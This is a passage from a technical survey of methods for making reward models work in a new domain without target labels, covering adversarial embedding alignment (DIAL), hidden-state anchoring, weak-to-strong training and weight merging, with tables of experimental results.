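L_distance is the critic's estimate of how far apart the domains are. On its own it would be meaningless, since the critic could make it a thousand times larger by multiplying every score by a thousand. The gradient penalty prevents this. ‖∇d‖ is the rate at which the critic's score changes as an embedding moves, and the penalty grows as this rate departs from 1. DIAL computes the penalty at source embeddings, at target embeddings and at random points on the lines between them, so the critic is only approximately 1-Lipschitz. L_preference is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. (The equation in the paper omits the minus sign, but the pseudocode includes it.)

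The critic maximizes L_distance − L_penalty. The language model minimizes L_preference + 0.01 · L_distance, and the reward head minimizes L_preference alone. In the translation experiment, one training iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw four labeled source pairs and four unlabeled target examples, and compute their embeddings.
2. Freeze the language model and update the critic three times, so that its estimate of the distance catches up with the current embeddings.
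3. Freeze the critic and update the language model to reduce both the estimated distance and the preference loss. Update the reward head to reduce the preference loss.

Suppose the critic's scores average 1.5 on English text and 0.3 on Korean text, so the estimated distance is 1.2. The reward head scores the preferred English answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, for a preference loss of 0.37. The language model's total loss is then 0.37 + 0.01 · 1.2 = 0.382. The distance adds little to this total, but it is the only term through which DIAL trains directly on the Korean text.

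These losses don't solve the correspondence problem, since the domains would match just as well if bad Korean answers landed near good English ones. Wu and Choudhury checked for this by plotting embeddings of legal-advice answers in two dimensions. Ordinary source training gradually separated good from bad answers in English but left the Korean ones mixed together. With DIAL, the good answers in both languages moved into one region and the bad ones into another, probably because pretraining had already placed many sentences near their translations.

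### Four transfer experiments

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with the unadapted source model and with two simpler methods. One adds a text-generation loss on the preferred source responses. The other, adapted from *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021), trains the model to predict the next word of target text while it learns the source preferences. This second method uses the same data as DIAL but has no critic.

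The table gives averages over the targets or samples in each experiment. The first three rows show pairwise accuracy, and the last shows Spearman correlation, which measures how well the ranking by reward matches the ranking by human grade.

| Transfer | Source model | Text-generation loss | Target-text prediction | DIAL | Target-trained model | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
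| English to translated answers | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 105% |
| Formal to informal English | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 57% |
| Ten labeled examples to full dataset | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 49% |
| Argument fragments to essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 14% |

The first experiment used 13,000 to 20,000 labeled pairs from each of three Reddit forums, which cover legal advice, science questions and simple explanations. A translation model translated the posts into Korean, Thai and Chinese. DIAL did better than the source model on eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, and did one point worse on the ninth, where the source model already matched the target-trained one. On average, DIAL recovered 105% of the gap between the source model and the target-trained model, but 69% if the reference is a model trained on both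 source and target labels. Target-text prediction didn't help on average, so exposure to target-language text was not enough by itself. The nine results are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from three sets of posts, each translated three times.

The second experiment changed the writing style but kept the language the same. The target was the original Reddit posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes, and the source was a formal English version written by a larger Gemma model. On all three forums, DIAL again did better than every other method that used no target labels. It raised accuracy on legal advice from 0.71 to 0.76, one point below the model trained on target data, but the gain on science questions was only two points.

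For the third, Wu and Choudhury drew ten labeled pairs from CValues, a dataset about the safety of responses, and used 130,000 other examples from the same dataset as unlabeled target text. They repeated this with three different samples of ten pairs. DIAL raised accuracy from 0.862 to 0.965 on one sample and from 0.852 to 0.943 on another. On the remaining sample, accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.852, a gain smaller than its standard error of 0.042.

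This experiment tests whether unlabeled text can make up for a shortage of labels. It doesn't test transfer between domains, since the labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution. The case is also unusually favorable, because a model trained on all the labels ranks 99.9% of the pairs correctly, while the best models trained with target labels on Reddit reach 78%. Safe and unsafe responses must therefore be very easy to separate, and a method only has to work out which group is which. Still, the result means that DIAL can improve accuracy even when there is no difference between domains to remove, and some of its gain on Korean may come from the same effect.

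The fourth experiment moved from short fragments of student arguments to whole essays, and DIAL had no clear advantage. Its Spearman correlation was 0.556, slightly below the 0.562 of the text-generation loss, which uses no target text. Its Pearson correlation, which also takes the size of score differences into account, was 0.577, compared with 0.567 for the text-generation loss. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs.

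### Why Korean answers were easier than essays

DIAL recovered 89% of the gap for Korean legal advice but, by Pearson correlation, only 18% for essays.

In the Korean experiment, the English labels already contained all the information about readers' preferences that the reward model needed. It only had to recognize the same qualities in another language, and matching embeddings can help with that. Matching can't supply the information missing when a model moves from fragments to essays, because fragment labels don't cover how a whole argument fits together, and unlabeled essays show what essays look like but not which ones graders prefer. A model trained on labels for both fragments and essays reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.860, so the network can judge essays well and the fragment labels don't prevent it from doing so.

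The Korean data were also close to ideal for matching, because the unlabeled Korean text was a translation of the labeled English text. DIAL is not given the pairs of corresponding posts, but a perfect match exists because every English post has a Korean counterpart. The two sets therefore have the same mix of topics and the same share of good answers.

On a real Korean forum, the proportions would be different. Suppose 10% of English posts and 40% of Korean posts are about rental deposits. If the two sets of embeddings match exactly, at least 30% of the Korean posts must be about deposits but share their embeddings with English posts about something else. The embeddings then can't reliably identify the topic, which may be necessary for judging the answer. DIAL's small weight on the distance offers some protection, because the preference loss can outweigh the pressure to match exactly. But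 no experiment so far shows how well DIAL would work on text originally written in Korean. The formal and informal posts have the same limitation, since one set is a rewrite of the other.

Both experiments also reuse the original preference labels, which rules out concept shift. All four use the same small base model, which averages only 0.561 on the translated answers when prompted to choose between them. A stronger multilingual model may already give translations similar embeddings, which would leave less for DIAL to correct. There seems to be no independent replication on a larger model or on Gemma-2b itself.

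### The odd-one-out test

Wu and Choudhury built an artificial task to test whether DIAL can prevent a reward model from learning the wrong rule. Each prompt lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the correct response is the one that doesn't belong. The categories are desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. The reward model learns from lists in which four foods come from one category, such as desserts, and is then tested on lists in which four come from another, such as fruits. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2.

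A model trained on dessert lists can get every answer right by learning "not a dessert". On fruit lists, if the odd item isn't a dessert (a sauce, for example), this rule can't distinguish the five foods, so the choice is a one-in-five guess. If the odd item is a dessert, the rule ranks it last. Since the odd item comes from each of the other four categories equally often, the rule would score about ¾ · 0.2 = 0.15, which is below chance.

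Over the 20 pairs of source and target categories, the source model averaged 0.318 and DIAL averaged 0.559, with DIAL scoring higher on every pair. The source models had therefore learned only a little more than a rule like "not a dessert", and in three cases they scored below chance. They did best when transferring between fruits and vegetables, scoring 0.649 in one direction and 0.708 in the other, perhaps because the two categories are similar enough that a cookie stands out equally in either list.

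This is good evidence that unlabeled target examples can help a reward model avoid learning a false rule. But DIAL still got 44% of the answers wrong on a task most people would find trivial. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on labeled target data, so we don't know how much of the gap to such a model DIAL closed.

DIAL could still learn "not fruit" in the reversed case that Wu and Choudhury describe, with a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target. Whether the critic can prevent this depends on how many wrong options the training data include. If the data include one right and one wrong option per list, half of the responses in each domain are fruits and half are vegetables. An embedding that records only the category then has the same distribution in both domains. The distance is zero and the source accuracy is perfect, so training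 does not correct the false rule. If the data include all four wrong options, as in Wu and Choudhury's experiment, 80% of source responses are fruits but only 20% of target responses are, and the critic can detect the difference. Ordinary preference data are riskier because they have only one rejected response for each preferred one.

Matching the two domains' embeddings can cause transfer to fail when it would otherwise have worked. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem in which a model trained only on source data is accurate on the target, but a model that also matches the embeddings does worse than random guessing.

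### How much target text to use

Wu and Choudhury also varied the mix of data for Korean legal advice while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Accuracy peaked with about 60% labeled English examples and 40% unlabeled Korean ones.

They had expected a peak somewhere in the middle. More source labels reduce the error on source preferences in proportion to 1/√N_source, and the error in estimating the distance shrinks like 1/√N_source + 1/√N_target. If every term has the same constant and s is the source share, the total error is proportional to

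2/√s + 1/√(1 − s)

This is smallest at s ≈ 0.61, very close to the experimental result. The agreement may be a coincidence, because there is no particular reason for the constants to be equal.

The best mix for a fixed number of examples is rarely the best for a fixed budget. Labels cost money, while unlabeled text is often free, so most developers would use all the target text they have and spend their budget on labels. A related experiment by Wu and Choudhury is more useful to them. It compared DIAL, given increasing amounts of unlabeled Korean text, with a model trained on English labels and the same amounts of labeled Korean text. The second model did clearly better with little Korean data, but DIAL nearly matched it as the amount grew.

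### Instability

In adversarial training, the critic and the embeddings keep changing in response to each other, and training doesn't always converge. Wu and Choudhury list this among DIAL's limitations. To keep training stable, they added weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, in the experiment with informal text, and cut the learning rate to a fifth of the usual value in the experiment with ten examples. A developer making such adjustments in a domain without labels can't directly tell whether they helped.

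The UDALM study reports less favorable results for adversarial training. Karouzos and colleagues used the same Amazon review benchmark as Shen and colleagues, but replaced the small network trained from scratch with BERT, a pretrained language model. The table shows average accuracy over the 12 transfers.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source training only | 89.9% | 0.7 |
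| Adversarial training with a domain classifier | 87.7% | 1.5 |
| Further pretraining on target text, then source training | 90.8% | 0.7 |
| UDALM | 91.7% | 0.4 |

UDALM first continues BERT's pretraining by training it to fill in masked words in target text. It then trains the model on source labels while still having it fill in masked words in target text. Karouzos and colleagues also gave the adversarial model the further pretraining and tried several weights for its domain loss, but it still did worse than ordinary training on source data.

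One cause they observed is that the network can raise the domain classifier's loss by making it label every source text as target and every target text as source. The embeddings then still separate the domains as clearly as before. Something similar could happen with a critic if the language model moves the source embeddings past the target embeddings instead of on top of them. The critic's extra updates in each iteration are meant to correct this before it goes far.

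Their measurements also cast doubt on the goal of matching the domains. Adversarial training brought the domains closer together but increased errors on the source task. UDALM had the lowest target error even though it barely reduced the distance between domains. Across the methods, they found no correlation between this distance and target accuracy.

The two review studies suggest that matching becomes less useful as pretraining improves. A domain classifier improved Shen and colleagues' small network by 2.9 points but made BERT 2.2 points worse, and BERT was already far more accurate without adaptation. The implementations differ, so the comparison is rough. DIAL is evidence against this trend, because it improved a pretrained language model by four points on translated answers, where target-text prediction made no difference. This may be because its critic works better than a domain classifier.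 But Wu and Choudhury also changed UDALM to predict the next word instead of masked words, and they appear to have left out its first stage of pretraining. Each team found its own method to be the best, so a comparison by a third party would be more convincing than either team's results.

Developers also have to decide when to stop training. Source accuracy is an unreliable guide because it can keep improving while target accuracy falls, as Zhao and colleagues saw with images of digits. For UDALM, Karouzos and colleagues could use the combined loss on source labels and target text, which requires no target labels. Stopping at its minimum gave 91.7% target accuracy, compared with 91.3% for stopping at the lowest source loss. DIAL's combined loss is harder to use because a low distance may mean either that the domains match or that the critic hasn't learned to distinguish their current features.

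### Matching without an adversary

Wu and Choudhury call for methods that don't need an adversary, and Shen and colleagues had already tested two such methods on classifiers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the averages of a fixed family of functions differ between the two domains, whereas a critic has to learn its function during training. Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares how the dimensions of the embeddings vary together in each domain. The network can reduce either distance directly.

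CORAL and MMD performed nearly as well as the critic. On the Amazon reviews, CORAL averaged 82.2% and the critic 82.4%. On the images, MMD averaged 92.0% and the critic 92.7%. Both methods avoid unstable training and scored within a point of the critic, so either would be a natural replacement for DIAL's critic. Nobody seems to have published a test of either replacement for reward models across domains.

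Closely related techniques have been used to remove a particular bias from a reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts responses into bins by a feature such as length, in effect treating each bin as a domain, and adds an MMD penalty when the reward model's outputs differ between bins. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) is closer to DIAL, since it alternates between updating a network that estimates the bias and updating the reward model to reduce both that estimate and the preference loss. These methods require the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance, while DIAL requires only a domain label for each text. However, DIAL can't distinguish a difference that should be ignored, such as the alphabet, from one that affects which answer is better.

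A reward model can also learn from unlabeled text without matching the two domains. *GRAM* (2025) pretrains a reward model on unlabeled data and then fine-tunes it on 5,000 labeled summaries. Accuracy on summaries was 56.5% without pretraining, 67.4% after pretraining on general data that excluded summaries, and 74.7% after pretraining on data from the target domain. More than half of the improvement came from data outside the target domain. GRAM uses target labels, so its results can't be compared directly with DIAL's, but they show that unlabeled target text can help even when the embeddings of the two domains remain easy to tell apart.

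## Preserving pretrained knowledge and merging model weights

During pretraining, a language model may already have learned much of what it needs to judge responses in the target domain. Training on source preferences can damage this knowledge by fitting the weights to one kind of text, or leave it unused if the source labels don't depend on it. A developer can limit how much this training changes the model, train the model on unlabeled responses first, or average its weights with those of a model already trained on the target subject. Unlike adversarial alignment, these methods don't train the model to represent the two domains alike.

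### How reward training can distort embeddings

A reward model replaces a language model's next-word prediction layer with a scoring layer. This layer starts with random weights w and gives a response with embedding h the score w · h. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the preferred response's embedding in the direction of w and the rejected response's embedding in the opposite direction. Both pushes have strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct preference.

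Early in training, p is about 0.5, so the push is large. Its direction is also random because w is random, so the language model starts adapting to a scoring layer that is unrelated to answer quality. The model and the layer soon fit each other on source text, but the embeddings of other text may lose distinctions learned in pretraining.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) take this explanation from earlier theoretical work on fine-tuning. As a remedy, they also tried freezing the language model and training only the scoring layers, but this gave the lowest accuracy of all the methods they compared, on the source and on both targets. The embeddings have to change somewhat for the model to judge well, so the aim is to limit the change without preventing it.

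### Keeping the ability to generate text

The method that Yang and colleagues propose keeps the next-word layer and trains it alongside the scoring layer. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_preference + α · L_text

L_text = −log σ(β · log π(y⁺ | x))

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the next-word layer gives the preferred response, and α and β are constants. Both layers use the same embeddings, so the embeddings have to retain the information needed to write a good response. The text comes from the source preference pairs, so the method needs no extra data.

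The loss has its origin in a worst-case argument. Yang and colleagues look for a reward model that fits the labels but doesn't let an adversarial policy earn very high scores, so they start by minimizing

L_preference + γ · max_π { E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The expression in braces is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, and a known formula gives the policy that maximizes it. Under certain assumptions, substituting this formula turns the second term into text-generation losses. But in the derivation the reward fully determines the policy, while the method gives text generation its own layer, so the argument motivates the method without proving that it works.

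They trained Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They tested it on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on human judgments of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (source) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 | Frozen language model | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
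| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Average or minimum of three reward models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text-generation loss helped more on the targets than on the source. With 40,000 pairs, it gave higher accuracy on both targets than ordinary training did with 400,000. But both targets are general English chat, so the shift is much smaller than a change of language or subject.

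Other researchers have had mixed results with this loss. *GRAM* reports that it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74.1% to 77.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one. In Wu and Choudhury's four transfers, a similar loss helped only with essays. The loss preserves the model's ability to write responses like those in the source data, which may not help much in judging Korean.

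### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a large model (the student) learns from labels produced by a smaller one (the teacher). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those labels and measured

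performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model trained on true labels. A student that merely copies its teacher recovers nothing. It can do better only by drawing on what it learned in pretraining, so this is a direct test of whether imperfect labels can bring out existing knowledge.

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, and reward modeling gave the weakest results. They recovered roughly 30% to 40% of the gap even after combining two techniques, one of which was to first train the student on unlabeled text from the task.

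A student may outperform its teacher because training makes concepts from pretraining more prominent instead of teaching new ones. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes this idea mathematically for reward models. The student in its analysis is a two-layer neural network, which is far simpler than a language model.

### Anchoring a model to its pretrained state

Le and colleagues combined weak labels with a change of domain. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student during training and penalizes the student for moving its hidden states (its internal vectors for each token) away from the copy's. For a prompt x with responses a and b, the loss is

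L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λ · [D(x, a) + D(x, b)]

D(x, y) = average over the tokens of y of ‖h − h₀‖² / d

Here q is the teacher's probability that a is better and p is the student's. The vectors h and h₀ are the final-layer hidden states of the student and the frozen copy, and d is the number of dimensions.

Suppose q is 0.8 and p is 0.7, so the first two terms come to 0.526. If every coordinate of every hidden state has moved by 10, D is 100 for each response. With Le and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.0001, the D terms add only 0.02 to the loss. The student can therefore change a lot if that helps it fit the labels. Using the frozen copy adds about 14% to the training time, and the developer discards the copy afterward.

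They picked λ by accuracy on held-out source data, which requires no target labels, and used the same value for every other dataset and model. The smallest of the three values they tried did best, so an even smaller one might do better. The strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest to their pretrained values but gave lower accuracy, which again suggests that the hidden states need to change somewhat.

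### The test across six datasets

Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a teacher on half of the training data, used it to label the other half, and trained a student on those labels. They then tested the student on the same dataset and on the other two in its category. They did this with Llama models (a 1-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student) and with Qwen3 models (a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student).

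ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other ways of training on weak labels, but these comparisons overlap. Twelve measure the student's gain over its teacher on the source, 24 measure its gain on a target, and 24 measure the target gain minus any loss on the source. The last two measures are identical when a student loses nothing on the source. For a developer who cares only about the target, the relevant measure is target accuracy, where ANCHOR came out ahead in 11 of 24 cases, more than any competitor. ANCHOR also had the highest average.

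The table shows target accuracy for students trained on HelpSteer3. The "true source labels" column is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels instead of the teacher's.

| Target | Models | Teacher | Ordinary student | ANCHOR | True source labels | Target-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 63.9% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
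| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 67.4% | 67.6% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Llama | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Qwen | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 71.3% |

In the last row, ANCHOR did worse than its teacher. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Better labels wouldn't have helped either, since the model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the teacher.

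A likely cause is that the two datasets reflect different preferences. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators followed different procedures. Results from SEAM, one of the competing methods, support this explanation. In SEAM, the pretrained student writes rationales based on general principles, and the teacher uses them to choose its labels. The resulting Qwen student reached only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, far below its teacher's 75.7%, but 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful. It learned HelpSteer3's standard less well but did better on Anthropic Helpful, where that standard may not apply. However, SEAM had the lowest average target accuracy of the four methods, so it isn't a safe default.

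### Why most of the gap remains

Le and colleagues split the distance between a student and the target-trained model into two parts:

A(target labels) − A(student) = [A(target labels) − A(source labels)] + [A(source labels) − A(student)]

Each A is accuracy on the target. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by learning from the source instead of the target, even with true labels. The second is the accuracy lost by replacing true source labels with the teacher's.

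| Method | Total gap | Cost of changing domain | Cost of weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | 6.37 points | 5.22 points | 1.15 points |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 points | 5.22 points | 0.23 points |

Anchoring removed most of the drop in performance caused by weak labels, but the change of domain caused about 96% of the drop that remained. If we treat ordinary weak-to-strong training as the unadapted source model, ANCHOR closed about 14% of the average gap to the target-trained model.

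On average, the anchored student did slightly worse than an unanchored model trained on true source labels. This counts against the idea that transfer fails mainly because training damages pretrained knowledge. If that idea were right, the anchored student should often do better, because it keeps more of that knowledge. The comparison isn't decisive, since the anchored student had worse labels. An anchored model trained on true labels would be a better test.

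Some evidence suggests that anchoring preserves useful information. Le and colleagues froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to the students' internal representations, using true HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier was right 60.0% of the time with ANCHOR's representations and 55.1% with an ordinary student's.

Cheaper ways to limit change also helped these Llama students, though less consistently. The table shows each student's gain in accuracy over its teacher.

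| Method | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Half as many dimensions for the LoRA updates | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| Stopping at the best source accuracy | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| Moving the trained weights a quarter of the way back | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Penalizing changes to the weights | +4.2 | +9.0 |
| ANCHOR | +8.2 | +7.9 |

With Qwen, by contrast, a smaller LoRA update, early stopping and moving the weights back all gave lower accuracy on both targets than ordinary training.

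ANCHOR also helped Llama reward models pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses. It raised the share of correct picks from 45.2% to 48.9% for models trained on HelpSteer3, and from 44.2% to 45.2% for models trained on Anthropic Helpful.

### When the weak labeler is outside its own domain

A developer could have the source-trained teacher label target examples and train the student on those pseudo-labels alone, instead of testing the student in a new domain. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that this can fail badly. When they tested it on degraded photographs, the students were less accurate than their teachers for 11 of the 19 types of degradation.

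Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and lets the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student trains on

Σ θᵢ · fᵢ(x), with Σ θᵢ = 1

where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of teacher i and θᵢ is its weight. At first, the student uses only examples on which all the teachers agree, with equal weights. Without this warm-up, it could lower its loss by favoring whichever teacher happens to match its own untrained predictions. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. In most image experiments, the most accurate teacher ended up with the largest weight, although no true labels were available to identify it.

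Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN on human preferences. They trained teachers on comparisons about helpfulness, then used them to label comparisons about harmlessness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on these labels with DPO and had GPT-4o judge its responses.

| Labels for training | Win rate | Weak-to-strong gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One teacher | 61.4% | 22% |
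| Three teachers, equal weights | 62.7% | 41% |
| Three teachers, RAVEN | 64.0% | 59% |
| True labels | 67.0% | 100% |

The teacher model had a win rate of 59.8%. The change of domain seems to have done little harm, because with a single teacher trained on harmlessness data, the student also recovered only 23% of the gap. But the student had three times as many training examples when the domain changed, which may have hidden some of the harm.

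The teachers in this experiment differed only in their random seeds. Weighting them can reduce errors that only some of them make, but if they all learned from the same labels to treat confident answers as good, weighting can't correct that error.

### Pretraining the judge on unlabeled responses

Ordinary pretraining seldom presents two alternative answers to the same question, so a language model may know a subject well but have little practice comparing answers about it. *GRAM* provides this practice without preference labels. In its first stage, the model learns to write two responses to each prompt, one after the other, by minimizing

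L = −log π([a, b] | x)

In the second stage, the model reads both responses in each labeled pair and learns to output the letter of the better one. Label smoothing discourages overconfidence by giving the wrong letter a target probability of 10% instead of zero.

The first stage can help even without data from the target domain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Unified-Feedback scored 85.1% on RewardBench with both stages, and about four points lower without the first stage. A generative judge trained on the same labels without either addition scored 80.0%, and an ordinary reward model with a scoring layer scored 74.1%.

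On the source data, that ordinary reward model did better than the plain generative judge, 69.3% to 66.8%. *GRAM* attributes the generative judge's better transfer to its more varied and difficult training task. The better transfer is also consistent with the distorted-embeddings explanation, because a generative judge keeps its next-word layer and does not adapt to a randomly initialized scoring layer.

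Pretraining on unlabeled text from the target domain improves accuracy further. In the summary experiment described earlier, pretraining on summaries instead of other responses raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Using a general mixture that included some summaries raised it by 4.2 points.

The gain may be smaller for a developer without the 5,000 target labels used there, because the model learns from those labels how to use its knowledge from the text. The method does reduce the number of labels required. Accuracy reached 75.6% with 3,000 labeled pairs of summaries, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000 pairs.

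### Merging a reward model with a specialist

For mathematics, programming and many other subjects, developers have published language models that they trained on worked examples. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combine such a specialist with a general reward model by averaging their weights:

θ_merged = λ · θ_specialist + (1 − λ) · θ_reward

The two models must have the same architecture and come from the same pretrained model. If θ₀ stands for that model's weights, the formula becomes

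θ_merged = θ₀ + λ · (θ_specialist − θ₀) + (1 − λ) · (θ_reward − θ₀)

With λ = 0.35, the merged model keeps 35% of the changes from learning the subject and 65% of those from learning preferences. The merge averages the main layers and the input vectors of tokens that both models share, and it takes the scoring layer unchanged from the reward model.

Merging requires no further training and no preference pairs from the target domain. It assumes that the two sets of weight changes work together, but the formula can't guarantee this because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights.

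Lin and colleagues merged a Llama 2 reward model with two mathematics models and a code model, all with 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on parts of RewardBench. The last column gives the share of grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark answered correctly when the reward model picks one of 16 solutions.

| Specialist | Mathematics | Code | Difficult chat | Safety | Best of 16 |
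| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 35.3% |
| MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 43.5% | 40.7% |
| MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| Code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 45.6% | 43.9% | not tested |

Merging a Mistral reward model with another mathematics specialist raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 55.0% to 85.0%, but raised the best-of-16 result only from 44.2% to 46.6%. The difference may arise because each RewardBench mathematics pair sets a reference solution against a wrong solution written by GPT-4. A reward model can get such pairs right partly by recognizing the style of a reference solution. Style helps much less in the best-of-16 test, where one language model writes all the solutions. The best-of-16 gains of 2.4 to 5.4 points are therefore probably a better measure of what merging adds.

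MetaMath improved accuracy on code slightly more than the code specialist did. Merging may therefore add a general ability to follow step-by-step reasoning as well as subject knowledge. Specific knowledge probably matters more in law and medicine, which Lin and colleagues did not test.

### Choosing the mixing weight

According to Lin and colleagues, finding a good λ depends on a small labeled set from the target domain. Accuracy falls when λ is too large, and they recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

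They also tried training the Llama reward model further on those few labels, a small set of mathematics comparisons. This raised its RewardBench mathematics score from 68.2% to 68.7%, while merging raised it to as much as 85.2%. A few labels can therefore help choose the merging weight even when there are too few to teach the model a subject.

A developer with no target labels could set λ to 0.35, which worked for both Llama and Mistral. This is a reasonable default for mathematics and code at this model size, but there is no evidence that it suits other subjects. Raising λ had different effects even in these two subjects. The score gap between better and worse responses kept shrinking in code, while in mathematics it first grew and then shrank.

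### From text to images

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) merges a vision-language model with a text reward model to judge answers about images, without any training on image preferences. This is possible because Llama 3.2 Vision is a Llama 3.1 language model with an image encoder and an adapter attached, and text reward models can start from the same language model. The merged model combines the language parts of both, then adds the image components from the vision model and the scoring layer from the reward model.

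Besides averaging, they tried task arithmetic, which adds both sets of changes to the pretrained weights:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ · (θ_vision − θ₀) + λ · (θ_reward − θ₀)

(The equation in the paper omits θ₀.) The two shares no longer have to add up to one, so λ = 1 keeps both sets of changes in full. Another technique, DARE, randomly drops some of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, which reduces interference between the models.

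The table shows results for two text reward models, Tulu 2.5 and Tulu 3. VL-RewardBench contains difficult pairs of answers about images. In the TextVQA test, the judge picks one of eight short answers to a question about text in a photograph.

| Judge | Tulu 2.5, VL-RewardBench | Tulu 2.5, TextVQA | Tulu 3, VL-RewardBench | Tulu 3, TextVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9% | 42.6% | 43.0% | 27.4% |
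| Text reward model with image descriptions | 43.8% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| Weighted average | 51.0% | 54.7% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 59.7% | 58.8% | 65.4% | 36.1% |

The vision model, prompted to act as judge, scored 42.9% on VL-RewardBench and 46.4% on TextVQA, below the 50.0% and 48.2% for random choice. Merging it with Tulu 2.5, which also scored below chance, produced a judge that scored above chance. The merged model also used the images, since removing them lowered the DARE version's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 59.7% to 44.5%.

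Tulu 3 gave higher scores on VL-RewardBench, but the merged versions in the table did worse than random choice on TextVQA. Tulu 3 alone did even worse than they did, so the merged models probably inherited its poor judgment of very short answers. One other combination of merging techniques reached 56.9%, but a developer would need TextVQA labels to know which combination to use.

Li and colleagues chose the merging settings using 400 labeled pairs of answers about images from the RLAIF-V dataset. A vision-language model had labeled the pairs, so this required no human preferences. But the best settings varied across benchmarks, and they used the same 400 pairs to choose settings for the Tulu 3 merges that failed on TextVQA. A validation set of image questions can still be a poor guide if the target task requires a different kind of answer.

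## Supplying labels in the target domain

A developer can try to produce the missing labels instead of working around them. They can have a stronger language model label target pairs, copy labels from source pairs to similar target pairs (most simply, by translating the source pairs and keeping their labels), or ask people to label a small sample. Only the human-labeled sample is direct evidence of what people in the target domain prefer.

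### Marking a stronger model's answers as better

One kind of pseudo-label doesn't even need a judge. A stronger model (the teacher) answers the target prompts, and the developer marks each of its answers as better than the one already in the dataset. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on three transfers:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles;
- from answers on an engineering forum to answers on a cooking forum;
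- from safe replies about cybercrime to safe replies about violence.

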